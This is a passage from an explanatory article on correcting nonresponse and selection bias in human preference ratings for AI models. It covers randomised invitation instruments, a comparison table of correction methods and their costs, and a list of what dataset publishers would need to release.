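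A developer could therefore mark which preferences are secure. The seven selection steps described earlier, each with a 5 percent skew, give a ratio of 1.41 and shift a gap by 0.34. Any lead smaller than 0.34 is open to doubt, however many people voted. A plausible range for r is hard to choose because rater pools have no record comparable to the past elections that provided a range for Chooi's correction. A value of ρ from a survey with different coverage would be a poor substitute.

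### Varying the invitation at random

Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, corrects for selection that depends on the answer by using randomised response instruments, such as invitations that vary in how insistent they are. Bailey (2024), in *Randomized Response Instruments*, argues that the best way to get such an instrument is to create it by random assignment.

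Suppose a company invites two random halves of a group to judge a pair of responses, offering one half $5 and the other $50. In the $5 half, 10 percent take part, and 60 percent of them prefer A. In the $50 half, 30 percent take part, and 54 percent of them prefer A. Because the halves were split at random, the difference shows that willingness to take part is related to the answer. If everyone who would rate for $5 would also rate for $50, the higher pay brought in another 20 percent of those invited, of whom (0.30 × 54 − 0.10 × 60)/0.20, or 51 percent, prefer A.

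The other 70 percent still did not answer, so the analyst must model how opinion changes with willingness to answer. If these nonrespondents resemble the people whom the higher pay attracted, A's overall share is about 52 percent. If support for A keeps falling linearly as willingness declines, its share is only 33 percent. The experiment is good evidence of selection bias and its direction, but the size of the correction depends heavily on the model.

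Selection can also differ between groups. In *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys*, Bailey (2024) applied the method to a 2019 survey and found signs that nonresponse had lowered measured support for Donald Trump among Democrats and raised it among Republicans. Weighting by party would not have removed either error.

Some instruments are not randomly assigned. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) uses interviewer experience as an instrument in a household survey in Botswana, where about 19 percent of the adults contacted had no final HIV result. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take a test but doesn't change whether they have HIV. This instrument works only if experienced interviewers did not go to areas with unusually high or low infection rates.

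An instrument also has to change participation noticeably. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examines a study that randomly varied an advance postcard, the questionnaire, the study's title and whether the prepaid incentive was visible. Together these had no clear effect on response (p = 0.418), so the researchers did not use them as instruments. They instead used records of repeated contact attempts, and report that this corrected the bias in estimated turnout.

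Companies with chat products are well placed to run such experiments. They could show a rating request once to some randomly chosen users and several times to others, and compare the answers. But repeated requests might annoy people and make their ratings harsher, in which case the instrument would change the answers as well as who gives them. The experiment also provides no information about people who have never used the product. The statistician Shiro Kuriwaki, quoted in *Survey Statistics*, cautions that with these instruments "no leverage comes for free". The post suggests that better recruitment and more information about respondents may be worth as much effort.

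### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What the developer needs | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting or copying labels | Raters' traits and population figures | Raters think like others in their group | More random error |
| Quotas or a panel drawn by lot | The same, with enough people in each group | The same | Extra recruitment or discarded data |
| Offsetting subsample | A range for relative participation | The true ratio lies in that range | Discarded data, one question at a time |
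| Random sample with traits only | A small survey | Recorded traits explain selection | Running the survey |
| Random sample judging the same pairs | A survey that includes the rating task | Those who decline think like those who answer | A high price per judgement |
| Bounds with follow-up | Intensive pursuit of nonrespondents | Nothing about the people still missing | Expense, and a range instead of a figure |
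| Randomised invitations | Control over recruitment | The invitation affects only who answers | Larger samples and a model for the people still missing |

Cheaper methods such as weighting can correct differences between recorded groups, but finding differences within those groups takes more expensive methods such as random sampling. A developer with a limited budget could weight the whole pool by traits such as AI use, then spend the rest on a random sample of people to judge a few hundred contested pairs. If their answers matched the weighted pool's, there would be little reason to pay for more. Otherwise, adding raters from the original recruitment channel would not help.

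### What dataset authors would have to publish

Outsiders can apply few of these methods to existing preference data. Sana and colleagues used PRISM because it is unusual in recording raters' demographic traits alongside their choices. To make correction possible, the people who release a dataset would need to include:

- the target population, and the instructions that raters received;
- an anonymous identifier for each rater, so that others can count people and give them equal weight;
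- raters' traits, including their use of AI, recorded in the same categories as a census or national survey;
- the number of people who were eligible, applied, passed the screening and stayed, with whatever is known about those who left;
- skipped pairs, ties and the judgements removed by quality filters;
- who wrote each prompt, and how prompts reached raters;
- pay, reminders and any random variation in the invitations;
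- a set of pairs that a random sample of the target population has also judged.

Some information about raters is sensitive because a few traits together can identify a person. Eckman and colleagues note that even weights calculated from those traits may raise confidentiality concerns. Publishers could keep the individual records private and release weighted results for several target populations. Others could then see how much the results depend on the choice of population, though they would have to trust the publisher's calculations.
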